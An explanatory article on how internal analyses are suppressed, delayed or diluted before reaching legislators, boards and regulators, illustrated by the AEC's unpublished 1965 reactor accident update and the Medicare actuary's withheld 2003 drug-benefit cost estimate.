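# Suppressed internal analyses: how cost and risk findings fail to reach legislators, boards and regulators

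## What it means for an internal analysis not to reach the people who decide

An internal analysis is a cost estimate, risk assessment, test result or research finding that people inside an organisation produce for its own use. Ministries, manufacturers and laboratories routinely produce them, and most stay internal because nobody outside needs them. A few matter to a decision that someone else has to make, such as a legislator's vote on a budget, a director's approval of a product or an official's decision to license it. There have been disputes over analyses that these people received too late or not at all, in cases involving cigarettes, fossil fuels, nuclear reactors, prescription drugs, aircraft and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

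In an invented case, a transport ministry has told parliament that a rail tunnel will cost 100 million. In March the ministry's estimator recalculates the cost as 140 million. Parliament votes in April, and the members whose votes will decide the result have said they will reject anything above 120 million.

### Five ways for the figure to go missing

*Suppression* means that someone with authority over an existing analysis keeps it from a person who asked for it or is entitled to it. For example, the chair of the transport committee asks for the latest estimate, and the project director orders the estimator not to send it. If the ministry sends the 140 unchanged in May, after the decision it bears on, that is *delay*. *Dilution* is harder to spot because something does arrive on time, such as a March briefing that mentions "some upward pressure on costs" but leaves out the number.

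Now suppose nobody gives an order. The estimator emails the figure to a busy section head, who assumes someone will revise it and files it. The project director still believes the figure is 100 million. This is *non-escalation*: the analysis stops below the person who could act. Or suppose the figure reaches the minister, who reads it, hears the estimator out, decides it includes too much allowance for bad luck, and stays with 100 million. This is *overruling*, which is an ordinary part of running anything, and the minister may be right.

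A minister who overrules a new estimate settles only what happens inside the ministry. Parliament still has the old figure, and if the committee chair asks for the new one and the minister refuses, the minister has also suppressed the estimate. Whether an analysis has reached "the people who decide" therefore depends on which audience is meant. An organisation can truthfully say that its leadership considered a finding, even when an outsider who had a right to see it never did.

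These categories are hard to tell apart in practice. An instruction in April to hold an analysis until after the vote is suppression, but by May it looks like delay. Suppression differs from non-escalation in that someone gave an instruction, and outsiders seldom have the evidence to show this. All of this holds even if the estimate of 140 is wrong and the tunnel comes in at 105, because the members still voted without the chance to weigh the estimate or question the person who made it.

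### What legislators, boards and regulators can demand

For legislators, the best-documented example is the US Congress, whose rules are set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). Congressional investigators rely mostly on informal requests, and agencies meet many of these in whole or in part. Every standing committee can also issue a subpoena, a formal order for testimony or documents that the recipient must obey unless a valid privilege applies. The Supreme Court explained in 1927 why Congress needs this power, writing that mere requests "often are unavailing" and that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete".

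The power to compel disclosure belongs to congressional committees, and so in practice to the party that controls them. An individual member can ask for information but generally cannot compel its release. A partial exception is a statute that lets seven members of the House oversight committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, request information that an agency "shall" provide. Whether a court would enforce such a request is an open question. An appeals court held in 2020 that members who sued under the statute had standing, but they dropped the case while the Supreme Court was reviewing it, and the Court vacated the ruling in 2023. Since that year the House has also required the committee's chair to be one of the seven, which removes most of the statute's value to the minority party.

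A company's board has a different claim to internal analysis, because management works for it. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, says in its principles of corporate governance that directors should act "on a fully informed basis". It takes this to mean, as good practice, that they should be satisfied that the company's key information and compliance systems are sound. The board's audit committee should also oversee internal audit and the relationship with the external auditor. A board can therefore ask its executives for almost anything, but it meets only occasionally and learns most of what it knows from the people it supervises.

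Delaware, where many large US companies register, has built case law around this weakness. Directors there must set up a system that brings them information, and must respond to "red flags", or signs of wrongdoing. In January 2023 a Delaware judge extended the duty to senior executives, in a case about allegations that McDonald's had a culture that condoned sexual harassment. According to the law firm Cadwalader, the judge refused to dismiss the claim against the company's former head of personnel, who had argued that only directors owe such a duty. In the opinion, *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the judge linked the board's supply of "relevant and timely information" to the officers who manage the company day to day. But according to another law firm, Morris James, officers are liable only if they consciously fail to make a good-faith effort to set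 up information systems, or consciously ignore red flags and don't report them upward. An executive who failed to pass on an unwelcome analysis through inattention would probably not be liable.

Regulators' statutory powers differ by industry. A regulator is strongest where a product needs its permission, since it can withhold approval until it has seen the tests. Pesticides work roughly like this in the United States, where the authorities assess toxicity studies and can re-evaluate a product later. Where a company can sell without a licence, the regulator has to know what to ask for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, uses cigarettes as a warning. Tobacco companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet the first US regulation, in 1966, required only a single line of warning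 on the packet. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, likewise know the most about what their models can do and what risks they carry. The report's comparison is about who holds the knowledge, and it expressly declines to assume that the motives are the same.

### Duties to volunteer, duties to answer, and no duty

Under a duty to volunteer, the holder of information must send it without being asked. US intelligence agencies, for example, must keep two congressional committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. The Congressional Research Service counted 3,359 new reporting duties created by the 2017–2018 Congress. Some reporting duties also guard against delay by requiring the executive to report and then wait before acting. Under a 2015 law, the president had to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran and could not ease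 sanctions until a review period ended.

A duty to answer applies only once someone asks. An act of 1789 obliged the Treasury secretary to give either chamber of Congress information on matters it referred to the Treasury, and a subpoena creates the same sort of obligation today. But the asker must know, or guess, that there is something to ask about. A member who asks for the published estimate for the tunnel can be told, truthfully, that it is 100 million and still not learn that an internal analysis exists.

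A company that studies its own product can usually keep the results private unless a particular statute, contract or investor-disclosure rule requires disclosure. Without such a requirement, keeping quiet may be shabby, even dangerous, but it isn't suppression in the strict sense, because nobody asked for the findings or had a right to them.

### Good reasons to withhold

Organisations need some privacy to debate alternatives, so US law protects agency documents that predate a decision and record the deliberations behind it. But agencies must release purely factual material that they can reasonably separate from the rest, and the protection "disappears altogether", in one appeals court's phrase, where there is reason to believe that misconduct occurred. A cost forecast is hard to classify under these rules because it combines facts, such as the tonnage and price of steel, with judgements,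 such as the allowance for things going wrong.

A 2021 Supreme Court case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a document is still a draft. The US Environmental Protection Agency had to consult two wildlife services about a rule on industrial cooling-water intakes, which can trap and kill aquatic animals. In 2013 the services drafted opinions that the rule would jeopardize protected species. Their decision-makers neither approved the drafts nor sent them to the agency, and concluded that more work was needed. The agency then changed the rule, and in 2014 the services issued a final opinion that found no jeopardy. When the Sierra Club, an environmental group, requested the 2013 drafts under the Freedom of Information Act, the Court ruled 7 to 2 that the services could withhold them.

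In *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling* (2021), the US Department of Justice told agencies that a document is not final merely because nothing came after it. It is final if the agency treats it as its settled view, with legal effect, and the label "draft" is relevant but not decisive. Justice Breyer, dissenting, wanted a lower court to look harder at whether the documents were preliminary drafts. He argued that a draft finding of jeopardy leaves the environmental agency so few options that it differs little from a final one. The concern also applies outside wildlife cases, because a manager whose signature is needed to complete a finding can keep an unwelcome one unfinished indefinitely.

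Trade secrets, personal privacy and security are also real interests, but they mostly affect who may see a document and under what conditions. US courts have held that a law against publishing information does not by itself allow an agency or a company to withhold it from Congress, since giving a document to a committee is not publication. Congress has sometimes limited its own access. Only its tax committees can readily obtain individuals' tax returns, and other committees need a special resolution. The presidential order on classification forbids officials to classify material to hide violations of law or avoid embarrassment. A committee can read sensitive papers at a secure site, accept redactions or meet in closed session. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that a government agency or a certified auditor may sometimes be a better recipient of information about AI than the public.

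Courts give great weight to legal privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Congressional committees have long claimed discretion to accept or reject it, weighing their need for the material against the harm of disclosure, although a remark by the Supreme Court in 2020 has put some doubt on that practice. Even in court, the privilege covers communications with the lawyer but not the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer on the estimator's email does not make the 140 million figure privileged.

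### Telling confidentiality from suppression

Most cases can be classified by asking whether the analysis was finished, whether someone asked for it, whether the organisation gave out a contrary figure or claim, and whether a decision depended on it. For the tunnel, the answer to all four is yes, and the committee chair's request is on file.

These factors don't add up to a score. An outsider may still have a right to an unfinished estimate, particularly if the organisation keeps repeating the older number. In that case the ministry can be honest simply by telling parliament that the 100 million is under review and that early work points higher. If nobody requested the analysis, the question is whether the organisation had a duty to volunteer it. If no decision depended on the figure, there may be little to complain of.

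A public claim that contradicts the internal analysis deserves the most weight, because it misleads people as well as leaving them uninformed. Bommasani and colleagues give an example from the oil industry. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 the institute published a policy booklet that played down climate risks. Six months earlier, John Laurmann, a Stanford engineer, had told the institute's own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Had the institute published nothing, its defenders could have argued that the briefing was private.

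### Routes past a blocked manager

Escalation means passing a concern to a higher level, or to a body outside the usual chain of command. The estimator's nearest route is an internal hotline or compliance office, which keeps confidential information inside the organisation but works only if the complaint is not sent back to the project director. In a company, the next step up is the board, usually through its audit committee, or the internal auditors who report to it.

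US federal agencies have more than 70 inspectors general, who work inside an agency but set most of their own priorities. They can see its records, issue subpoenas and take complaints from staff in confidence. When an inspector general reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the agency head must send the report to Congress within seven days and may add comments but not alter it. For the tunnel, that would get the 140 figure to the committee before the vote. But inspectors general cannot order a correction, and the heads of eight agencies, including the Defense and Justice departments, can halt their inquiries on national security and a few other grounds. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing a presidentially appointed inspector general, but President Trump removed a number of them without notice in 2025.

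Some auditors work for the legislature. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, can sue an agency for records, and the director of the Congressional Budget Office can obtain data and estimates directly from departments. The estimator then doesn't have to come forward, provided the auditors think to ask.

An employee can also go straight to a regulator or a legislator. A regulator can help only if the matter falls within its powers. Federal civil servants have had a statutory right to give information to Congress since 1912. Anyone can go to the press, which cannot compel an answer but can reach legislators, boards and regulators at once. Going to the press also offers the least control over trade secrets and personal data, and often the least protection against retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other punishment for making a report). How far the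 law protects an employee depends on what the report concerns and who receives it.

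## The reactor accident study that the US Atomic Energy Commission did not publish, 1964 to 1973

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) oversaw the making of nuclear weapons. A 1954 law also gave it the jobs of encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and deciding whether those stations were safe enough to license. The same law required it to keep a single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, "fully and currently informed" of all its activities, so the AEC had to report information without being asked.

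In June 1965 the Joint Committee was considering whether to renew the law that insured reactor owners against a catastrophe. The AEC sent the committee a two-page letter that left out the agency's new estimates of the harm a catastrophe could do. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992) gives the fullest account. Walker was a historian at the AEC's successor agency and had complete access to the files.

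### A worst case for an insurance law

In the mid-1950s private insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million. Manufacturers and utilities told Congress that a severe accident could cost far more, and that the industry could not grow unless the government carried some of the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and limited total compensation to $560 million. If damages exceeded that limit, victims would have to appeal to Congress.

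Before acting on the bill, the Joint Committee asked the AEC how likely a major accident was and how much damage it would do. The AEC gave the job to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which nine universities ran under contract. The resulting report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (March 1957), is usually called WASH-740 after its file label.

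The Brookhaven scientists assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough for 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. They placed it 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an antinuclear newsletter. In the worst of their three cases, a large amount of radioactivity escaped in very unfavourable conditions, killing up to 3,400 people, injuring 43,000 and causing $7 billion in property damage. The liability limit would have covered 8 per cent of the property damage.

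The likelihood of such an accident was much less certain. The educated guess was between one chance in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The report had little effect in Congress, which passed the act after a short debate.

### The update

By 1964 the coal industry was campaigning against the Price-Anderson Act as a subsidy to a competitor. Its allies in Congress asked why taxpayers should insure plants that their owners called safe. At a hearing on a small amendment, Representative Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee asked, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update the Brookhaven study before it sought an extension of the act. AEC commissioner James Ramey said it would.

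Kenneth Downes, who had directed the 1957 study at Brookhaven, took on the new one. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, chaired a steering committee of agency staff. Some members hoped for better results because engineers had added safety systems since 1957. But reactors had also grown, and a larger reactor holds more radioactive material. The Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey would produce 515 megawatts of electricity.

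Downes's team declined to estimate probabilities, saying it had neither the expertise nor the data. It also did not count on the new safety systems, because it understood its task as finding the worst accident that nobody could show to be impossible. In December 1964 Downes described that accident to the steering committee. The core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor melts and drops to the bottom of its steel vessel, the emergency systems fail, and a large hole opens in the containment building. Radioactivity could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

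The figure of 45,000 deaths that people now quote from the update was a working estimate, for which Walker cites the steering committee's minutes and an AEC press release of June 1973. Brookhaven left casualties out of its draft because it thought the numbers too doubtful and too likely to provoke an emotional reaction. The team planned to publish the other quoted figures, $17 billion of damage and 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres of contaminated land, later in a separate document. Pennsylvania covers about 119,000 square kilometres, so the upper end of that range roughly agrees with the comparison to the state.

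Later summaries, such as the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, add 100,000 injuries and describe the update as a 1965 issue of the report, which wrongly implies that the AEC published it. Walker gives no injury figure. Brookhaven told the steering committee that the new consequences were 40 to 100 times worse than those of 1957, but 45,000 deaths is only about 13 times the 1957 figure of 3,400, and $17 billion is less than three times the earlier $7 billion. Walker doesn't reconcile these figures, which are best read as a range of estimates the team made at different times.

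### What to do with it

The AEC did not want to publish the results because they would help opponents of nuclear power. But if the scientists instead assumed that the safety systems worked, the estimated damage outside the plant would be so small that Congress might question why the industry needed government insurance.

In December 1964 Beck proposed two reports. The first would be short and explain in words that the estimated consequences of an accident were worse than in 1957. A technical report would follow some months later with the calculations, but would not relate them to liability. Beck denied wanting to hide anything, since both reports would be public.

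Beck had also hired a consultancy, the Planning Research Corporation, to estimate the missing probability. It had about 1,500 reactor-years of American experience to work from, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. The firm could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. If the true chance were one in 500, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe. The firm believed the real chance was smaller but could not show it. A second method, which relied on expert judgement, gave estimates between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 trillion. According to Wellock, the AEC's regulatory staff thought the estimates useless.

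Early in 1965 Beck took the drafts, which no longer included damage figures, to the reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade body. Its chairman, Harold Vann, asked whether the results meant that nobody should build more reactors. Downes said no, but that "complete reliance must be placed on engineered safeguards". Vann later wrote to Beck that the report's assumptions were so far from reality that he questioned its purpose, and suggested a brief statement to Congress instead. Many delegates at an American Nuclear Society meeting that February wanted the AEC to abandon the update.

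The five commissioners learned of the problem only on 17 March and were inclined to follow Vann's advice. One of them, John Palfrey, reconsidered and argued for publication. The AEC was considering reactors near large cities while telling Congress that reactor owners still needed protection. Palfrey thought this amounted to calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the companies. He warned that withholding the Brookhaven reports would make the AEC "look still worse".

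Staff prepared a "Short Form" and a "Long Form" for Congress, neither of which gave any damage figures. The commissioners chose something shorter. On 18 June Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, wrote to the Joint Committee that a major accident was even less likely than in 1957, that its consequences could be "substantially more", and that both points strengthened the case for the act. Seaborg had shown a draft to Holifield, who endorsed it. Walker doesn't say whether Holifield knew the damage figures.

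The letter gave the committee as a whole a diluted version of the findings. It arrived in time and was accurate as far as it went, but a member reading it could not have guessed that Brookhaven's new worst-case damage estimate was $17 billion. Congress renewed the act for ten years and kept the $560 million limit, about 3 per cent of that estimate. The new figures would probably not have defeated the extension, since the 1957 report had mattered so little, but they bore directly on the size of the limit, and members had no chance to use them in debating it.

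When reporters from the trade journal *Nucleonics* learned of the study, Ramey persuaded its editors to print nothing about it. In August David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked Palfrey for a copy. Palfrey, who had argued for publication five months earlier, eventually replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". The AEC could defend this reply because the drafts were unfinished, but refusing to give them to Pesonen was suppression. Pesonen made that accusation in *The Nation* in October.

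### Could the AEC have published with a caveat?

The AEC's staff had a serious argument against publication. Unlike the Medicare cost estimate kept from Congress in 2003, which forecast what its makers expected to happen, Brookhaven's figures described an accident that nobody involved expected, in which the safety systems and the containment failed together. Without a likelihood beside the figure of 45,000 deaths, readers could not compare the risk of a reactor with that of a dam or a chemical plant. Stanley Szawlewicz, of the AEC's reactor development division, predicted that opponents would ignore whatever the agency wrote about how improbable the accident was.

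The history of WASH-740 partly supports this. By the 1970s Time magazine wrote that its casualty figures had "probably caused more disaffection with nuclear power plants than any other argument". In 1965 there was less evidence of this effect. Walker notes that opponents of the three most contentious reactor projects of the period had rarely mentioned the 1957 report.

The AEC could have published the update with a caveat, as it had done in 1957. Beck had already drafted one. It gave the consultancy's ceiling of one in 500 and the experts' guess of perhaps one in a billion. It also mentioned hundreds of minor incidents at reactors, and cracks and corrosion that in several cases could have led to serious accidents. Beck concluded that a severe accident was very unlikely but possible. This was a fair summary, but the AEC had difficulty with it because it would not have reassured many people.

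The argument about misleading the public is also weaker when applied to the Joint Committee. Its members oversaw the nuclear weapons programme and could have heard the figures in closed session, with Beck and Downes there to explain them. In the committee's case, the AEC was more likely worried that the figures would leak.

### Freedom of information and the 1973 release

Pesonen could not use a freedom of information law in 1965 because Congress did not pass one until the next year. The law lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if it refuses, but requesters have to describe the records they want. The AEC's critics could describe the update because Palfrey had mentioned it in a speech in December 1964 and Pesonen had written about it.

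The AEC still turned away requests from antinuclear groups. It also refused Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, who as an individual member could not compel its release, and offered a new study instead. Wellock attributes the eventual release to Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, who threatened to sue. Nuclear Monitor credits a freedom of information request by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC. Both accounts can be true, since a suit under the Freedom of Information Act follows a refused request.

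The AEC gave in and released the papers in 1973, eight years after the vote they were relevant to and before a judge could rule on whether the drafts were exempt from disclosure. An agency holding similar drafts today might keep fighting in court, given the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling on the unfinished wildlife opinions.

### The Rasmussen study

By then the AEC was preparing a reply. In 1972 it had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate both the probabilities and the consequences of reactor accidents. Rasmussen's team used fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure such as the loss of cooling water back to the pumps, valves and power supplies that could cause it. With a failure rate for each part, an analyst can calculate the probability of the whole chain of failures.

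The AEC's general manager thought the study would "bury WASH-740", in the words of a staff member's notebook. Ramey was more nervous and wanted convincing probabilities before anyone looked at consequences. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said at a meeting in January 1973. Wellock suggests that the coming headlines about 45,000 deaths made Rasmussen's work look more like a solution. In May Rasmussen told the commissioners that the chance of a core meltdown with serious health effects was roughly one in a million, and they approved the full study.

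In the draft of August 1974, Rasmussen's team put the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, about 60 times the one in a million previously assumed. The team traced most of the risk to small leaks, human error and faults that disable several systems at once, but found that the consequences would usually be low. For the worst case, CCNR's *Introductory Note*, a page by a Canadian campaign group, quotes 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 cases of radiation sickness. The second figure is easy to confuse with Brookhaven's 45,000 deaths.

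Critics attacked the summary, in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. The comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident. It also compared well-understood risks, such as plane crashes, with Rasmussen's very uncertain estimates. Reviewers found gaps in the data, faulty calculations and too little peer review, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected part of the study. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that year restored much of the study's credibility, because Rasmussen's team had identified the kinds of weakness that led to the accident. Regulators still use the study's method.

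A probability estimate therefore did not give the AEC the protection from controversy that its staff had hoped for in 1965. Congress did become more careful about timing. A bill it passed in October 1974 to extend Price-Anderson would not take effect until the Joint Committee had reported on a study, almost certainly Rasmussen's. In a memo, the Ford Library's *Enrolled Bill H. R. 15323 Price-Anderson Act Amendments* (1974), President Ford's staff objected to the clause as "a unique and serious constitutional issue", and the administration sent Congress its own draft in June 1975.

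### Promoter and regulator in one agency

A regulator can demand a hazard finding that a company withholds, but the AEC both regulated and promoted nuclear power. Beck worked on the licensing side of the agency and Szawlewicz on the development side, and the same five commissioners decided what the agency would publish. Beck, the senior regulator involved, at first wanted to publish more than the industry did, and gave up only when the commissioners decided otherwise.

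Outside checks were weak too. The Joint Committee was as eager as the AEC for nuclear power to grow, and people moved between them. As the committee's staff director in the 1950s, Ramey had suggested the rather arbitrary figure of $500 million for the government's cover. Later, as an AEC commissioner, he promised Holifield the update and then helped keep it out of the press.

The coal lobby had the strongest motive to ask awkward questions, but in the spring of 1965 it reached an unwritten truce with the AEC. The agency would stop criticizing coal for air pollution, and the coal industry would stop criticizing reactor safety. At the June hearings, coal representatives mentioned the update once, in passing. Walker found it unclear whether the AEC had the update in mind when it agreed to the truce.

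Walker calls the AEC's fear of the figures understandable and its decision not to publish "probably inevitable", but also inept, because too many people already knew about the study. More broadly, Walker judges that the agency's commitment to nuclear development "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program". Congress separated nuclear development from safety regulation in 1974, when it abolished the AEC and made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission an independent safety regulator.

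## The Medicare drug benefit cost estimate kept from Congress, 2003

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, covered about 41 million people in 2003 but had no general prescription drug benefit. President George W. Bush wanted to add one, and that November the House of Representatives approved the final bill by five votes. As with reactor insurance in 1965, most members voted without a figure that a federal agency had already calculated. This time congressional staff had repeatedly asked for the figure, a cost estimate, and an official had ordered the person who held it not to answer.

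That person was Richard Foster, who had been chief actuary of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) since 1995. CMS is the agency within the Department of Health and Human Services that runs Medicare. An actuary forecasts what insurance will cost. The official was Thomas Scully, who had run CMS since 2001.

### Two estimates of one law

Congress had set a limit of $400 billion over ten years for the new law. On 20 November 2003 the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills will cost for legislators, put the cost of the final version at $395 billion for 2004 to 2013 (Holtz-Eakin, 2003).

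Foster's office had been producing much higher figures for months. An estimate dated 11 June 2003 came to $551.5 billion, Stolberg and Pear (2004) reported in *Mysterious Fax Adds to Intrigue Over Drug Bill*. Foster's figure varied between $500 billion and $600 billion while Congress rewrote the bill, according to Government Executive's *Medicare actuary details threats over estimates*. Foster finished estimating the cost of the final law on 23 December, two weeks after Bush signed it. The administration announced the result, $534 billion, at the end of January 2004.

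Only the $395 billion and $534 billion estimates describe the same law, and they differ by $139 billion. The $551.5 billion estimate was for an earlier stage of the bill, so subtracting $395 billion from it overstates the disagreement. Holtz-Eakin and Foster explained the sources of the $139 billion difference at a House Ways and Means Committee hearing in March 2004. The figures below are in billions of dollars for 2004 to 2013, and small mismatches are due to rounding.

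| Part of the law | Foster's office | CBO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to drug plans and employers, less premiums | 479 | 448 | 32 |
| Extra help for people on low incomes | 239 | 192 | 47 |
| Savings in Medicaid, the programme for poorer people | −123 | −142 | 18 |
| Other drug provisions | −85 | −89 | 4 |
| Private health plans within Medicare | 46 | 14 | 32 |
| Everything else | −23 | −28 | 6 |
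| Total | 534 | 395 | 139 |

Much of the gap came from different assumptions about how many people would sign up. Foster expected 94 per cent of people on Medicare to use the drug benefit, while CBO expected 87 per cent. CBO had left out people who had already turned down Part B, another optional part of Medicare, even though the government paid three-quarters of Part B's cost. Foster also expected about 75 per cent of the poorer people eligible for extra help to claim it, while CBO expected two-thirds.

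Foster's office forecast a higher bill for private plans than Holtz-Eakin (2004) did, even though it thought the plans would be cheap to run. It reasoned that low costs would let the plans offer rebates and extra benefits, which would attract 32 per cent of Medicare's members, compared with the 9 per cent Holtz-Eakin expected. Medicare would pay more for many of these people than they would have cost in the traditional programme, so their switching would raise spending.

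Foster told the committee that his office and CBO had worked independently and in good faith, and that they often differed. In 1997, his office estimated that a budget law would save Medicare $517 billion over ten years, while CBO estimated $394 billion. That time, the actuary's figure was more favorable to the law.

### Requests, refusals and warnings

Democratic staff had long been able to ask Foster questions directly, which Scully disliked. "My view was that the actuary is part of the executive branch," he told Stolberg and Pear.

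The Government Accountability Office (GAO) described the warnings in *Department of Health and Human Services—Chief Actuary's Communications with Congress* (2004). In May 2003 Foster gave the Republican staff director of the Ways and Means Committee figures on enrolment in private plans, and Scully rebuked him for it. In June Scully had an aide, Jeff Flick, tell Foster not to answer the committee's requests and warn him that "the consequences of insubordination are extremely severe". GAO dates this message to 4 June, but the e-mail Foster later made public is dated 20 June.

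On 17 June Cybele Bjorklund, a health policy aide to the committee's Democrats, asked Foster to price a provision that would make traditional Medicare compete with private plans. When she called a week later, Foster told her he could not give her the figure because he might lose his job. She then called Scully, who by her account replied, "I'll fire him so fast his head will spin." Her boss, Representative Pete Stark, issued a press release about the threat the next day, but it got little attention so close to the vote. Hours before the House voted, Bjorklund received part of what she had asked for, without any cost estimates. The bill passed by 216 to 215.

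The requests continued into the autumn. Democratic committee staff wanted the total cost, and Senators Mark Dayton and Edward Kennedy wanted estimates of the premiums that members would pay. Foster never got permission to answer the senators, although Scully did let him brief the staff of another Democrat, Max Baucus. Years later, in *Retiring Medicare Actuary Reflects On The Politics Of Health Care Spending*, Foster told Carey that Scully had passed on the answers that helped the case for the bill and withheld those that opponents might use. Bjorklund first saw the June total on 30 January 2004, when an anonymous sender faxed it to her office.

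Scully denied threatening to fire Foster and said that he had "curbed" him on only one request. He told the department's investigators that he could not remember every case, but that in those he did recall, the person asking might not have sat on a committee responsible for Medicare, or might have wanted the figures only to defeat the bill. He claimed no legal privilege, only the right to supervise Foster's work. In a letter quoted by California Healthline in *Bush Administration Officials Testify Regarding Foster's Medicare Claims*, he wrote, "I, as his supervisor, would decide when he would communicate with Congress". The investigators believed Foster and Bjorklund about the threats. In *Thomas Scully and Richard Foster Investigation*, Dara Corrigan, the acting head of the inspector general's office, concluded that Scully had warned Foster of disciplinary action and had told a congressional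 aide that he would fire him. Scully never disciplined Foster.

Senior officials in the administration knew about the estimate. Foster said he had shared his higher figures from June with Doug Badger, Bush's health policy adviser, and James Capretta at the White House budget office. The health secretary, Tommy Thompson, testified that "we knew all along" that the administration's figure would be higher. Some Republicans in Congress also knew. Nancy Johnson, who helped negotiate the final bill, told Stolberg and Pear that she had seen the numbers but discounted them because she thought Foster's assumptions were flawed. Tom DeLay, the House majority leader, said he learned of the numbers only in January.

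People who saw Foster's estimate were entitled to prefer CBO's, but withholding it from Bjorklund and the senators was suppression. Scully also kept using the lower number in public. "We are spending $400 billion," he wrote in a letter that the New York Times published on 20 November. This was roughly CBO's official figure, but he did not tell readers that his own agency's actuary disagreed with it.

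Whether anyone above Scully took part in the decision remains unknown. The inspector general looked only at dealings between Scully and Foster and had no authority over White House staff. The committee's Democrats moved to subpoena Scully and Badger in April 2004, but the Republican majority set the motions aside by 23 votes to 16.

Foster asked a department lawyer about the order and was advised that Scully had the authority to give it. He then planned to resign and had begun drafting newspaper articles, but his managers talked him out of resigning. They argued that the publicity would last a couple of days and that Scully could then replace him with someone less scrupulous.

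### Would the bill have failed?

Charles Rangel, the committee's senior Democrat, told Foster's hearing that the bill would not have had the votes "if the true cost was known". The margins make this plausible. In June, one member switching from yes to no would have defeated it. In November, the House passed the final version by 220 to 215, after Republican leaders held the vote open for nearly three hours to win over reluctant members. Three switches would have defeated that version. Thirteen House Republicans had said they would oppose a bill that cost more than $400 billion, so they could have defeated it if at least three of them had voted yes and then switched.

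We can't tell from the arithmetic whether they would have switched. Any of the thirteen who voted no in November could not have switched to no. The others might have meant $400 billion by CBO's estimate, which Congress must use under its own budget rules, and still supported the bill because CBO put its cost at $395 billion. They might also have decided, as Johnson did, that Foster was wrong.

The leadership would also have responded if Foster's figures had been public. It might have cut the benefit further or traded other favours for votes. After the House and Senate passed separate versions in the summer, the Congressional Budget Office priced the drug programme alone at $415 billion in one and $432 billion in the other. *House, Senate Medicare Bills Both Exceed $400B Limit*, from KFF Health News, reported that the two House chairmen leading the negotiations had promised to bring the final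 bill under $400 billion, which they later did. How Democrats would have voted is harder to predict. Their own proposals would have cost nearly $1 trillion, so a higher price was not in itself a reason for them to vote no, and the largest reason Foster's estimate was higher was a forecast that more poor people would get help.

Disclosing the estimate would most likely have made the negotiation harder and perhaps led to a different bill. The case that disclosure would have mattered is much stronger here than for Brookhaven's damage figures, which probably wouldn't have stopped the renewal of reactor insurance.

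### Three legal opinions

Jack Maskell, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, wrote the first opinion for Rangel in April 2004, working from press reports of the allegations. *Agency Prohibiting a Federal Officer from Providing Accurate Cost Information* (2004) relied mainly on the Lloyd-La Follette Act of 1912, under which nobody may deny or interfere with a federal employee's right to give information to either chamber, a committee or a single member. Congress passed the act in response to orders from Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and Taft that staff approach Congress only through the heads of their departments. Taft's order covered even replies to questions from members. Maskell concluded that an order like Scully's "would appear to violate" the act.

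The 1912 right is hard to enforce because courts have held that employees cannot sue under it. Maskell also doubted that Scully had committed a crime. The federal offences of concealing facts from Congress and obstructing its inquiries appear to require a formal investigation, and a member's question about a pending bill probably doesn't count as one. Maskell thought Foster had been right to obey, since an employee who defies a direct order risks a charge of insubordination. The usual advice is to comply and challenge the order afterwards, but that is little help when Congress needs the information for an imminent vote.

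In July Corrigan confirmed that CMS had withheld estimates that members and their staff had requested. She found no crime, but would have referred Scully's conduct to the department as a possible breach of its ethics standards if he had not left for a law firm in December. On the main legal question, she agreed with Scully that Foster had no authority to disclose information independently and that the administrator had "the final authority to determine the flow of information to Congress".

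Corrigan had consulted the department's lawyers, who asked the Justice Department for an opinion. Both argued that a law stopping Scully from controlling Foster's contacts with Congress would be unconstitutional in this case, because it could force the release of classified or privileged material and would weaken the president's control over the executive branch. Congress had tried to protect the actuary in 1997, when Republicans were frustrated at how little information they could get from the office under President Clinton. That statute requires the actuary to follow "professional standards of actuarial independence" and allows dismissal only for cause. But the passage calling the actuary's independence in helping Congress "vital" is in the report that accompanied the statute. When Foster reminded Scully of the report, Scully told him, in unprintable terms, that it meant nothing.

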